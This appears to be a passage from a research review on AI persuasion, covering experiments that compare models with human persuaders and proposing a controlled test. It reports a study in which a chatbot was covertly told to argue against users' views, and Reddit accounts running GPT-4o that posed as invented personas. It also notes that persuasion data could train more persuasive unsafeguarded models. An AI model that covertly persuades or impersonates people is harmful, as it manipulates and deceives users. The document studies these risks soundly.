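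A resident can read a 200-word leaflet in about a minute, whereas the median conversation with a model in the debater experiments lasted 14 minutes. The difficulty of getting people to start conversations is therefore a weaker objection to the claim, which concerns written arguments, than to predictions about persuasive chatbots. However, most of the evidence that models beat experts comes from conversations, and the models' lead was smaller in writing.

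### Eight weeks of covert argument

A company that runs a popular chatbot already has people's attention and could try to persuade them without telling them. Velez, Nikolovski and Kalla (2026), in *Eight weeks of stealth AI persuasion has little effect on political views*, tested this with a chatbot they built themselves. They recruited registered voters in California, Florida and South Dakota, who used it for four weeks to get accustomed to it. The researchers then randomly divided 3,160 of them into three groups for the next eight weeks:

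- The control group used an ordinary version of the chatbot.
- The covert group used a version with instructions to argue against the participant's view on universal basic income, a regular government payment to everyone, whenever the subject came up naturally.
- The third group used the ordinary version for eight weeks and then had one openly persuasive conversation about basic income as part of the final survey.

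The table compares the two kinds of persuasion. The second row converts the researchers' five-point scale to the usual 0 to 100.

| Measure | Eight weeks of covert argument | One open conversation |
|---|---|---|
| Effect in standard deviations | 0.034 | 0.36 |
| Effect on a 0 to 100 scale (points) | about 1 | about 12 |
| Effect on support for a $1,500 monthly payment (percentage points) | 1 | 21 |
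| Median length of the sentences about basic income (words per conversation) | 54 | 212 |

The open conversation moved people about as far as the models did in the debater experiments. The covert argument moved them a tenth as far. Its 1-point effect on support for the monthly payment is indistinguishable from zero (95% confidence interval −1.6 to 3.7).

One reason is that basic income rarely came up. Velez and colleagues paid participants to hold at least ten conversations a week, but after five weeks only a third of the covert group had seen any mention of it. They then added an economic news story and some suggested topics about money to everyone's version. By the end, 60% of the covert group had seen a mention, but the chatbot had raised basic income in only about 3.4% of conversations.

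The rarity of covert arguments does not explain the whole difference. Velez and colleagues estimated that the effect on participants who received one was 0.068 standard deviations, a fifth of the effect of the open conversation. Participants in the top third for openings in their earlier chats had more than twice as many persuasive conversations as those in the bottom third, but were no more persuaded. A short remark in a conversation about something else is probably much less persuasive than a discussion of the subject itself.

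Timing also favoured the open conversation, because participants answered the survey questions straight after it. Many of the covert arguments had come weeks earlier and had time to fade. Among people whose chats offered an opening in the 24 hours before the survey, the covert effect was 0.099 standard deviations, about three times the overall figure. That comparison is only suggestive, since participants' choice of topics determined who was in this group.

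The covert group rated the chatbot as more biased and more intent on persuading them, and they were less willing to recommend it or keep using it. But they trusted the chatbot about as much as the control group did and sent about as many messages during the eight weeks.

The result might understate what a determined company could do. Velez and colleagues deliberately kept the instructions mild and did not train the models to be more persuasive. Participants also knew they were in a study. But the researchers chose a subject on which few Americans have firm opinions, and they gave the chatbot extra chances to raise it. They expect smaller effects on a more divisive issue or in a prominent election.

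People sometimes bring up politics themselves when talking to chatbots, which gives a company an easier opportunity to persuade them. Velez and colleagues cite Anthropic figures for the last week of September 2026, when about 0.5% of American conversations with Claude concerned elections or voting and about 5.8% touched on politics, public policy or social issues. These shares are small, but the total number of conversations is very large.

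The experiment is weak evidence against the claim itself. A leaflet that argues for free buses is openly persuasive, and all 200 of its words would be about buses, so it resembles the open conversation more than the covert one. It differs from both conversations because residents can throw it away.

### How quickly the effects fade

Hackenburg and colleagues recontacted the participants in their debater and canvasser experiments in September 2026. Of those who had discussed policy, 2,782 rated their attitudes again, 5 to 10 months after the conversation. The table compares their results with those from the immigration experiment by Chen and colleagues, who surveyed participants again after five weeks. That experiment tested a chatbot against a three-minute video of a teacher explaining why undocumented students should pay the lower tuition fees that colleges charge state residents. Its results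 also appear here on a 0 to 100 scale.

| Persuader | Time until the second survey | Effect at first (points) | Effect later (points) | Share remaining |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Claude 3.5 Sonnet | 5 weeks | 9.1 | 5.2 | 57% |
| Teacher in a video | 5 weeks | 8.7 | 4.9 | 56% |
| Models, on British policies | 5 to 10 months | 12.9 | 1.9 | 14% |
| Debaters, canvassers and laypeople, on British policies | 5 to 10 months | 7.3 | 0.4 | 5% |

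More than half of the effect remained after a month, but very little after most of a year. By then, the models' lead over the human persuaders had fallen from 5.6 points to 1.5 (95% confidence interval 0.5 to 2.4), and the human persuaders no longer had a detectable effect.

The follow-up doesn't establish that a model's arguments have a longer-lasting effect than human persuaders' arguments, because the human persuaders' later effect could have been as high as 1.9 points, about a quarter of their initial effect. It is fairly good evidence that a model's effect is real and outlasts the chat. Hackenburg and colleagues argue that if people had only been telling the researchers what they wanted to hear, the change in their answers would probably not have lasted for months.

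In the donation experiment, neither Claude nor the canvassers had a detectable lasting effect on giving. About four and a half months after the conversation, participants received another £1 and again decided how much to give to Save the Children. The difference between the Claude and canvasser groups was only 1.4 percentage points (95% confidence interval −2.2 to 5.0). The lack of a detectable lasting effect would matter to a charity that wants regular donors, though perhaps not to a fundraiser who collects the money during the conversation.

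The fading of a message's effect matters less when a campaign can choose when to send it. If a city's consultation on bus fares closes on Friday, the effect of a leaflet that arrives on Tuesday only has to last three days. A campaign to change what people think about public transport over ten years has a much harder task, and so far there is little evidence that a model would help.

Repeating the message might make the effect last longer. The weekly surveys by Velez and colleagues show no sign that the effects of covert arguments built up over eight weeks, but most participants saw few or none of these arguments. Nobody has yet tested whether a series of open conversations, or a series of leaflets, would work better.

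Conversations with a model may also be better at creating doubt than commitment. In *AI Weakens, But Does Not Strengthen, Political Attitudes*, researchers told a model either to weaken or to strengthen participants' political views. The conversations reduced people's confidence in their beliefs for up to 21 days, but the study found no evidence that they could increase it. This would make a model less useful to a campaign that mainly wants to keep its existing supporters.

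### Elections and campaign advertisements

In experiments that Hause Lin and colleagues published in *Nature* in 2025, voters talked with a chatbot that supported one of the leading candidates in a real election. AEI's *AI chatbots are reshaping political persuasion* reports that more than 2,000 people took part in the American experiment and that the conversations lasted about six minutes. The chatbot arguing for Kamala Harris moved likely Trump voters 3.9 points towards Harris on a 100-point scale, about four times the average effect of advertisements tested during the 2016 and 2020 elections. In Canada and Poland in 2025, the chatbots moved people by about 10 points.

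These are large effects for election campaigns. According to *AI chatbots can persuade voters*, a commentary on the research, political advertising realistically changes vote choice by less than one percentage point. But "four times" is a rough comparison, because that figure is a share of votes rather than a movement along a scale, and the advertising figures come from different experiments with different participants.

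A better comparison uses the same participants and the same questions. Chen and colleagues (2025) found no consistent difference in persuasiveness between Claude models and videos, including real campaign advertisements of 30 to 60 seconds. When they repeated the comparison in August 2025 with four newer models, the models were more persuasive. The models raised support for cheaper college tuition for undocumented immigrants by 20.3 percentage points, compared with 13.5 for the advertisement.

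The models also won on a second issue, opposition to a higher minimum wage, by 13.6 points to 5.9. That result is less reliable because a technical fault replaced the advertisement with a blank page, so the researchers took the advertisement's effect from their earlier study and adjusted it for differences between the two groups of participants.

The newer models may have been better at arguing, but they also wrote more. The median chatbot wrote 614 words per conversation in the August experiment, compared with 281 in the second experiment of the earlier study. An advertisement of up to a minute has room for perhaps 150. The models' win can help a campaign choose between a chatbot and an advertisement, provided it can get voters to talk to the chatbot, but the models and the human teams were not writing the same kind of text.

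The experiment also produced evidence that using more facts doesn't always make a model more persuasive. Chen and colleagues used the factual instruction from the levers study in half of the models' conversations. It made no clear difference overall, but it reduced GPT-4.1's effect from 17.1 percentage points to 12.7. A campaign that gave its model a library of research and told it to use as many facts as possible might therefore get less persuasive arguments from some models.

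### When opponents answer

Most of the experiments measured how one side's argument affected people who heard nothing from the other side. In a public campaign for free buses, for example, opponents would send out leaflets of their own.

Opposition makes a campaign's net effect smaller, but it doesn't necessarily reduce the advantage of the better leaflet. Suppose the model's leaflet raises support by 6 points, the team's raises it by 4, and the opponents' lowers it by 5. If the effects add up, support rises by 1 point with the model's leaflet and falls by 1 with the team's. The model's leaflet still does 2 points better, which could decide a close vote.

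An advantage in experiments may not carry over fully to public life, where opponents can read a leaflet before they reply and build their answer around its weakest statistic. An argument full of factual claims gives them more to attack, and one false figure could discredit the rest. A careful team of experts might do better than a model under those conditions.

Opponents can also attack the source. Velez and colleagues cite research by DiGiuseppe and Robison, who found that models persuade less when people perceive them as politically biased, and by Orchinik and Rand, who found that a brief lesson in AI literacy helps protect people against political persuasion. Warnings like these could reduce the model's advantage if residents knew that a model had written the leaflet.

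If both sides use the same model, neither gains an advantage from it. The claim could still hold, since a campaign whose team had no model would fall behind. Hackenburg and colleagues think influence could then pass to the companies that supply the models, because they decide which positions their models will argue for.

### The size of the audience

Ben Tappin, one of the researchers behind the debater experiments, argues that studies of persuasion focus too much on how persuasive a message is. The total effect of a message is the number of people who see it multiplied by its average effect on them. In *For Digital Mass Persuasion, Exposure Matters More Than Persuasiveness*, Tappin points out that audience size varies far more than average effect. Widely seen content often reaches tens or hundreds of times as many people as typical content, but the most persuasive messages are rarely even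 tens of times as persuasive as average ones.

The models in the debater experiments were roughly one and a half times as persuasive as the debaters. Tappin's reasoning implies that a campaign using debaters could match the models by reaching about 50% more people. For many campaigns, that would be easier than finding a better argument.

Tappin's point is mainly about how a campaign should spend its money, and it doesn't settle who writes the better text. Sometimes the audience is fixed. A leaflet may go to all 90,000 households in a city, or a decision may rest with a 40-member council whose members will all read every submission. The campaign can then improve its result only by making a stronger case.

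A model could also reach a larger audience, because it can write thousands of messages for almost nothing. Chen and colleagues note that flooding social media might be more cost-effective than chatbots. But more posts don't guarantee more readers, since everyone else can produce more too.

### The dispute over influence outside experiments

Tadepalli (2026), in *Where is all the AI persuasion?*, accepts that AI out-persuades experts in studies but finds no evidence that this ability carries over to public life. Every political campaign and intelligence agency has access to the technology, so if the ability did carry over, Tadepalli would expect to see signs of it.

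The AI Security Institute's *What have we learnt about how AI systems can influence people?* (2026) lists reports of extremist groups using AI to expand recruitment and of influence operations using it to produce content in many languages. The British institute, which ran the debater experiments with Oxford researchers, adds that such examples do not show how effective the influence is.

Tadepalli's argument is strong against the idea that a machine can persuade anyone of anything, because effects that large would be hard to miss. It is weaker against the claim that models can out-persuade expert teams. If a model's leaflet gained a campaign half a percentage point more than a team's would have, nobody could tell from the election result. Campaigns seldom keep a randomly chosen control group, and those that do have little reason to publish their results.

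Researchers from Zurich tried to measure persuasion in an ordinary setting by secretly posting arguments by GPT-4o on the Reddit forum Change My View. This was a serious breach of research ethics. Forum members had not agreed to take part, and the accounts posed as a rape victim, a trauma counsellor and a Black man opposed to Black Lives Matter, among others. The researchers abandoned the study after a backlash.

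Linch (2026) reports in *Current AIs out-persuade professionals in lab settings* that the accounts changed minds at a rate that put them at the 98th percentile of the forum's users. This is weak evidence about experts, because the accounts were compared with whoever happened to post on the forum, not with skilled writers randomly assigned to the same discussions. Much of the persuasion may also have come from the invented life stories. Forum members had come looking for arguments, so the result is no evidence about people who would rather not hear them.

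Linch, who writes for the research organisation Forethought, thinks the deception made the experiment more realistic in one respect, since people who use AI for illegitimate ends will also lie. Overall, though, Linch ranks current AI systems somewhere between the median person and the median professional at persuasion, broadly construed. Linch accepts that models beat experts in the experiments, but gives more weight to how little influence they appear to have had outside them.

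This estimate conflicts less with the debater results than it seems to, because Linch defines persuasion very broadly, to include building relationships, capturing attention, shaping what whole societies take for granted, and inventing ideologies. A model could be poor at all of these and still write a better leaflet than a team of consultants. Linch also expects the situation to change, and argues in *Why I worry about superhuman AI persuasion* (2026) that AI could soon exceed the best human persuaders.

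Hackenburg and colleagues acknowledge that limited attention and existing opinions have always made lasting change difficult, and that few people outside a paid survey would spend 14 minutes discussing pensions with a stranger. They still expect access to the best models to matter in contests where two sides compete for the same audience. Simon and Tadepalli mostly ask how far AI can move the public at all, which is a different question.

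## An experiment that would test the claim

Nobody has yet given a model and an expert team the same evidence, asked both to argue in writing for the same positions, and measured how much their texts changed readers' views. Such an experiment could test every premise of the claim except the last, which concerns people who aren't paid to read.

The experiment would compare three kinds of persuader: a model alone, an expert team, and an expert team that uses the same model. Each would write with four versions of the evidence library, producing 12 groups of texts: no library, studies only, studies and surveys, and all three kinds of evidence. Comparing persuaders with the same library would show which is most persuasive with the same evidence, and comparing each persuader's results across libraries would show what each kind of evidence adds.

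The numbers below are one workable choice:

1. The experimenters list policy proposals under debate this year and draw 30 positions from the list at random.
2. They build a library for each position and freeze it before anyone starts writing.
3. Ten teams of five people, and the models, write the arguments. Each persuader has two days per position and 300 test readers, whom it can divide among as many drafts as it likes.
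4. Each persuader submits two versions of its argument, one of 200 words and one of up to 1,000.
5. Fact-checkers examine every claim in both versions.
6. Participants rate their support for a position, read one text about it and rate their support again. A control group reads about an unrelated subject.

Drawing positions at random stops the experimenters from choosing topics that suit one side. *Generalizing survey experiments using topic sampling* recommends this method and applies it to party cues, which tell people where the parties stand on a policy. The cues' effect varied considerably from policy to policy. Hackenburg and colleagues built a suitable list for the levers study. They collected 611 topics from the polling company YouGov, removed the unsuitable ones, and added positions from 15 main areas of British politics.

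A team cannot forget a library it has read, so no team should write about the same position twice. Each position gets eight human arguments, each from a different team, covering the four libraries with and without access to a model. Each team writes about 24 positions, three under each of these eight conditions. The models write four more arguments per position, one for each library. This produces 360 arguments, or 30 in each of the 12 groups.

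Teams should finish the positions without a model first, since they might otherwise copy habits picked up from it. But they will then have had more practice by the time they use a model, which could make it seem to help them more than it does.

The experimenters should use models from several companies, because Chen and colleagues found that Claude models were consistently more persuasive than those of three competitors. They should also write the models' instructions in advance and test them only on positions other than the 30 in the experiment. If they adjusted the instructions after seeing results for those 30, the models' performance would partly reflect human work on the same positions.

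All persuaders get test readers, including those without the library of past trial results, so the experiment measures how much the library adds to their own small test. If the true effects of a persuader's drafts had a standard deviation of 1 point, testing three drafts on 300 readers would add only about 0.4 points to the persuader's effect.

### Safeguards

The model may already know what is in the library. *Temporal Leakage in LLM Backtesting* (2026) describes the same problem in forecasting, where a model can recall the outcome of an event from before its training data ended. In a persuasion experiment, a model that had seen a published leaflet trial in training could use that evidence even in the group with no library, which would make the library look less useful than it is. The proposals and trial results should therefore be newer than the training data, preferably by several months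 because the exact cutoff is often uncertain, and unpublished trials are safer still.

Web search can cause a similar leak, even when it is restricted by date. *Temporal Leakage in Search-Engine Date-Filtered Web Retrieval* (El Lahib, Xia and colleagues, 2026) tested this with 393 forecasting questions whose answers were already known, limiting Google searches to pages from before a set date. For 71% of the questions, Google returned at least one page with important later information, and for 41%, a page that gave away the answer. One article from 2016, for example, had a sidebar about a missile launch in December 2023.

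These leaks made a model look far better at forecasting. On 93 questions, its average squared error was 0.11 with documents containing leaks and 0.24 with clean documents, about the same as with no documents. To avoid this problem, nobody in the persuasion experiment should have access to the web, and any documents should come from the frozen library. Working without a library is rather artificial for the human teams, since professionals normally look things up, but the restriction gives both sides the same access to documents.

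The experiment needs both texts of unrestricted length and texts of about 200 words, because testing either kind alone could mislead. Without a limit, a model might win by including five times as many facts. A limit prevents that, but it could also hide an advantage that would matter on a web page. Hackenburg and colleagues had trouble keeping models to a set length in live chats, but with written texts, software can reject any short version outside 190 to 210 words.

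Readers should not know who wrote a text, although evidence is mixed on whether this matters. Noels and colleagues describe an experiment in which people judged the same arguments less persuasive when labeled as written by AI than when labeled as written by a human, especially an expert. But in *Labeling Messages as AI-Generated Does Not Reduce Their Persuasive Effects* (2025), messages moved people by 9.7 points on average, and labels made no significant difference even though about 95% of the people who saw a label believed it. Labels may affect what people say about an argument more than they affect people's views.

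People may also recognise a model's writing. In *Toward Meaningful Transparency for AI Chatbots*, at least 98% of participants knew they were talking to a chatbot, with or without a label. The experimenters should therefore print all the texts in the same layout and, as the last question, ask readers to guess who wrote them.

The two texts must also have identical introductions. In the same chatbot experiment, telling people that the chatbot was trying to persuade them, and how, cut its effect from about 13 points to 6. If the introductions led readers to think the team's text was a campaign leaflet and the model's was neutral information, that difference could determine which text was more persuasive.

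Fact-checkers should also work without knowing who wrote each text. A model can do the first pass, but it should not be a model that wrote any of the texts. El Lahib and colleagues used the same model to detect leaks and to make forecasts, and they warn that it might misread a document in the same way both times.

Counting false claims does not show whether they persuaded anyone. To find out, an editor can remove or correct them and show the new version to additional readers. If the original moves people by 8 points and the corrected version by 5, the false claims contributed about 3 points. (The correction should keep the length the same, or the experiment will confuse falsehood with length.)

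Finally, the experimenters should register their analysis before collecting data. With 12 groups, two lengths and several outcomes, they could make dozens of comparisons. Even if nothing had any effect, 20 independent comparisons at the usual 5% level would give a 64% chance of at least one statistically significant result. The main comparison should be between the model alone and the expert team without a model, both with the full library. The outcome should be immediate attitude change from the 200-word texts.

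They should also register what would count as a tie, because failing to find a difference doesn't show that there is none. *Toward Meaningful Transparency for AI Chatbots* set a limit of 3.7 points in advance. The label's estimated effect was 0.1 points, with a 90% confidence interval from −2.0 to 2.1. The whole interval lay within the limit, so the researchers could conclude that any effect was small.

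### Choosing the outcomes

Participants rate their attitudes immediately after reading, a month later and about six months later. The one-month survey is useful because much of the effect may disappear by six months. In the levers study, 36% to 42% of the effect of a conversation with GPT-4o remained after a month. If a 2-point lead faded at that rate, about 0.8 points would remain, which the experiment could still detect by combining groups.

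The experiment also needs to measure an action that requires some effort, because the most persuasive text may not be the one that gets people to act. Hackenburg and colleagues found no detectable correlation between effects on support and effects on signing in either of their petition experiments (0.18 across the eight strategies in the second). A real petition would suit most policy positions. As in those experiments, only people who completed the whole form would count as having signed.

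Each participant reads about three positions but sees a petition only about the last one. Three petitions in a row would annoy people, and signing the first might make them feel they had done enough.

The last outcome is how much accurate knowledge readers gain. A short quiz would measure this better than asking readers how much they feel they have learned, since false claims also make people feel they have learned something. For the bus scheme, the questions could cover what free travel would cost, how many young people would use it, and what happened to employment in cities that tried it. The fact-checkers should write the questions before reading any of the texts and include facts that each side would prefer to leave out.

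Suppose the scheme would cost £8 million a year and the control group's average guess is £24 million. If readers of one text guess £9 million and readers of another guess £2 million, both texts have corrected the overestimate, but the second has led its readers to underestimate the cost. It could do this without a false sentence, for example by giving only the cost of the first three months.

### How many readers, teams and positions

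Suppose the experimenters want to detect a 2-point lead on a scale where people's answers have a standard deviation of 30 points. Much of that variation existed before anyone read anything. If people's earlier and later answers have a correlation of 0.8, accounting for the earlier answers reduces the standard deviation to:

30 × √(1 − 0.8²) = 18 points

The number of readers needed in each group is then:

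2 × (1.96 + 0.84)² × 18² / 2² ≈ 1,270

Here 1.96 corresponds to a 5% significance level and 0.84 to 80% power, an 80% chance of detecting the lead if it exists. Each group would need about 3,530 readers without the earlier answers, or about 2,260 with them if their correlation with the later answers is 0.6.

Asking people twice may slightly distort the results. Jordan, Ollerenshaw and Trexler (2025), in *Repeated Measure Designs are Superior for (Most) Experimental Survey Research Applications*, repeated six well-known experiments with 13,163 Americans and found that effects were a little smaller when people had answered the question beforehand. This is the opposite of the enlargement mentioned in the first section. They still recommend asking twice in most cases, because the gain in precision usually outweighs the distortion.

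The calculation assumes that the only source of chance is which readers end up in which group. But the experimenters also want to know about teams and positions they did not test. In the debater experiments, the models' lead ranged from 3.0 to 9.6 points across ten policies, roughly what one would expect if the lead had a standard deviation of 2 points from policy to policy. Individual persuaders differed by about 0.7 points within their groups, and whole teams might differ by 1. With those assumptions, the uncertainty in the average lead is:

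standard error = √(2 × 18² / readers per group + 2² / positions + 1² / teams)

Extra readers reduce only the first term. The smallest lead that the experiment has an 80% chance of detecting is 2.8 times the standard error.

| Teams | Positions | Readers per group | Smallest detectable lead (points) |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1 | 1,270 | 6.6 |
| 1 | 1 | 100,000 | 6.3 |
| 3 | 10 | 1,270 | 3.1 |
| 3 | 10 | 100,000 | 2.4 |
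| 10 | 30 | 1,270 | 2.4 |
| 10 | 30 | 2,500 | 2.0 |

Increasing the number of readers from 1,270 to 100,000 hardly helps if there is only one team and one position, because the extra readers reveal nothing about other teams or positions. An experiment with ten teams, 30 positions and 1,270 readers per group is as good as one with three teams, ten positions and 100,000 readers. The table makes these designs look slightly better than they are, because it ignores differences in quality between texts by the same team.

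*Crowdsourcing hypothesis tests* (2020) shows how much results can depend on who prepares the material. Fifteen research teams independently designed studies to test the same five hypotheses on more than 15,000 participants. For four of the five hypotheses, different teams' materials produced statistically significant effects in opposite directions. Differences in skill between teams explained almost none of the variation. The teams were scientists designing studies rather than professionals writing leaflets, but the result is a good reason to recruit several teams and collect many texts from each.

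The main experiment needs 65,000 readings, with 2,500 for each of the 12 groups at each length and 5,000 for the control group. The tests of drafts need another 108,000. If each person reads three texts, the total comes to about 58,000 participants, compared with 76,977 in the levers study.

Paying the teams would cost much more than paying the participants. Ten teams of five people, each working for 48 days, would work 2,400 days in total, which would cost £960,000 at an assumed £400 a day. Paying each participant £4 for a 20-minute session would cost about £230,000 in total. The table shows that it would be a mistake for a researcher on a tight budget to hire fewer teams and recruit more participants.

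Some outcomes need larger groups. If about 20% of readers sign the petition, detecting a 2-percentage-point difference takes about 6,500 people on each side. Combining all the libraries and lengths gives about 6,700 for each kind of persuader, which is just enough if the variation between teams and positions is small. The six-month survey needs even more people, because the models' lead in the debater experiments shrank to about a quarter of its original size after 5 to 10 months. Detecting a 2-point lead that shrank as much would take about 17,000 returning readers on each side, but if two thirds came back, there would be only about 13,000.

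### What each result would mean

The experimenters should write down their interpretations before they see the data. Otherwise, almost any result could become support for the claim.

| Result | Interpretation |
|---|---|
| The model leads only when both sides have the library | The model makes better use of evidence than the team, as the claim implies |
| The model leads by the same amount with and without the library | The model is more persuasive, but access to evidence is not the reason |
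| The model leads only in the longer version | Its advantage comes from volume, so it would help with a web page but not a leaflet |
| Correcting the false claims removes the model's lead | The model persuades more only by misinforming readers |
| The model beats the team without a model but not the team with one | Campaigns should give their teams a model, not replace them |
| The model changes more attitudes but wins no more signatures | The claim holds for opinions but not for action |

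For the first row, the experimenters have to test whether the lead with the library differs from the lead without it. Finding that only the first is significant isn't enough, because the two leads might be 2.1 and 1.9 points, one just above the threshold and the other just below. Testing the difference takes twice as many readers per group as testing a single lead, which is one reason for having 2,500.

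A library could also help the model without increasing its lead over the team. If trial results raised the model's effect from 6 points to 8 and the team's from 5 to 7, the lead would still be 1 point. The fourth premise, that survey data and trial results improve the choice of argument, would then be true, but it would not explain why the model won.

If the model tied with the team using it, the professionals may have submitted its text almost unchanged, or their improvements may have cancelled out their mistakes. Saving every draft would help to show which happened. If the team using the model won clearly, the claim would be false for the strongest human opponent, even if the model alone had beaten everyone else.

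### What existing studies cover

Existing studies have used most parts of this design. *Prosocial Persuasion at Scale?* (2026), for example, compared donation appeals by GPT-4.5 with appeals by writers who had an academic background in behavioural science. Participants read six social media posts and could give each charity part of a $0.10 bonus. The model's appeals outperformed the human ones. The table compares this study with the earlier ones closest to the proposed experiment.

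| Study | Human side | Same evidence for both? | Form | Main measure |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Debaters and canvassers (Hackenburg and colleagues) | Individuals | No shared library | Live chat | Attitudes and donations |
| Political consultants and GPT-4 | Individuals | Neither side had a library | Written | Attitudes |
| Campaign advertisements (Chen and colleagues) | Finished advertisements | No | Chat against video | Attitudes |
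| Donation appeals (*Prosocial Persuasion at Scale?*) | Writers trained in behavioural science | No shared library described | Written | Ratings and small donations |
| Wine newsletters | Staff writers | Partly | Written | Purchases |
| DeepDebater | Student debaters | Roughly | Written | Coaches' ratings |
| Consulting firm and ChatGPT-4 | Professionals, some using the model | No shared library | Written | Readers' ratings |

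None of the studies combines a team that wrote for the contest, a shared library and a measured change in attitudes. DeepDebater comes closest to giving both sides equal evidence, but it reports only coaches' ratings. The studies that measured attitudes gave the two sides no shared evidence. No study tests separately how access to research studies, surveys and trial results affects the same persuader. For teams that use a model, the only evidence is ratings from one study, whose model is several generations old.

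### Cheaper partial tests

The best first step is to test the models alone, which would show whether the library makes a model more persuasive. The 120 arguments that the models write in the full design cost almost nothing to produce. Testing the short versions with 2,500 readings per library would take 10,000 readings, or about 3,300 participants, who would cost about £13,000 at £4 each. A control group would add to that. If the library made no difference, a campaign would have little reason to build one for persuasion, although it might still want one for accuracy.

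*Toward Meaningful Transparency for AI Chatbots* is a good model for a test of this size. Its researchers changed only what participants learned about the chatbot, recruited 1,500 people and finished collecting data in six days. They used 60 policy issues, so the result did not depend on one subject. But they chose issues on which an earlier chatbot had been especially persuasive, which makes differences easier to detect and the average effect larger than it would be for policies in general.

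A second inexpensive test would compare teams with their own members. Five professionals would each write a leaflet alone, then write one together on a different position, with the order and positions varying between teams. This would show whether a team is a stronger opponent than the individuals whom models have already beaten, and it wouldn't require a model. It would still need several teams, for the reasons given above.

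Researchers could also ask campaigns for leaflets they have already tested and have a model write alternatives from the same brief. The researchers would not have to pay teams, but they could not be sure what evidence the original writers had. Campaigns might also share only their best leaflets, which would be harder for the model to beat than a typical team's work.

These tests could make the main comparison cheaper by showing which groups to drop, but they can't replace it. If surveys did not improve a model's arguments in the first test, the full experiment might need only three versions of the library.

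### Risks of running and publishing the test

An experiment that measures which arguments persuade also produces training data for more persuasive models. In the levers study, Hackenburg and colleagues trained a reward model on such data and used it to make an open model small enough to run on a laptop as persuasive as a much larger commercial one. Anyone with similar data could do the same, without the safeguards that companies build into their models.

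The UK AI Security Institute does not allow its researchers to share such transcripts with third parties. Hackenburg and colleagues say this is because transcripts often contain personal data, and because those labelled by how well they persuaded could be used to train persuasion models. For the debater experiments, they published 24 example conversations, the analysis code, and enough data to reproduce the results, including measurements taken from the transcripts.

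Under this policy, outsiders can repeat the calculations, but they cannot read all the conversations to judge whether the debaters argued badly or the fact-checking software missed something. In a test of expert teams, readers would want to see the teams' texts before accepting that a model had beaten good professional work.

The proposed experiment would pose a smaller risk than releasing chat transcripts. Its texts would contain nothing written by participants, and there would be only 720 final versions. Each text would have about 83 readers, giving its score a standard error of about 2 points, so the score would mostly reflect chance. The drafts would add perhaps a thousand more texts with similarly imprecise scores. But someone could combine these data with other collections, and the scores would be more useful together than individually.

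A reasonable compromise would be to publish the texts and each group's average result, but not each text's score. Approved researchers could analyse the individual scores on the institute's computers. The experimenters should also delay publishing the texts if they plan to test later models on the same positions, because a new model might learn the winning arguments in training.

Participants also face a risk, because some will read false claims about real policies. Hackenburg and colleagues ended their petition experiments with an explanation to every participant. In this experiment, an immediate correction would spoil the later surveys, because they would also measure the correction's effect. One solution is to correct false claims straight away and follow up only people who read accurate or corrected texts. The experiment could not then measure how long the effect of false claims lasts,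 but it would not leave anyone misinformed for six months. The experimenters should also exclude any proposal that participants will soon vote on.
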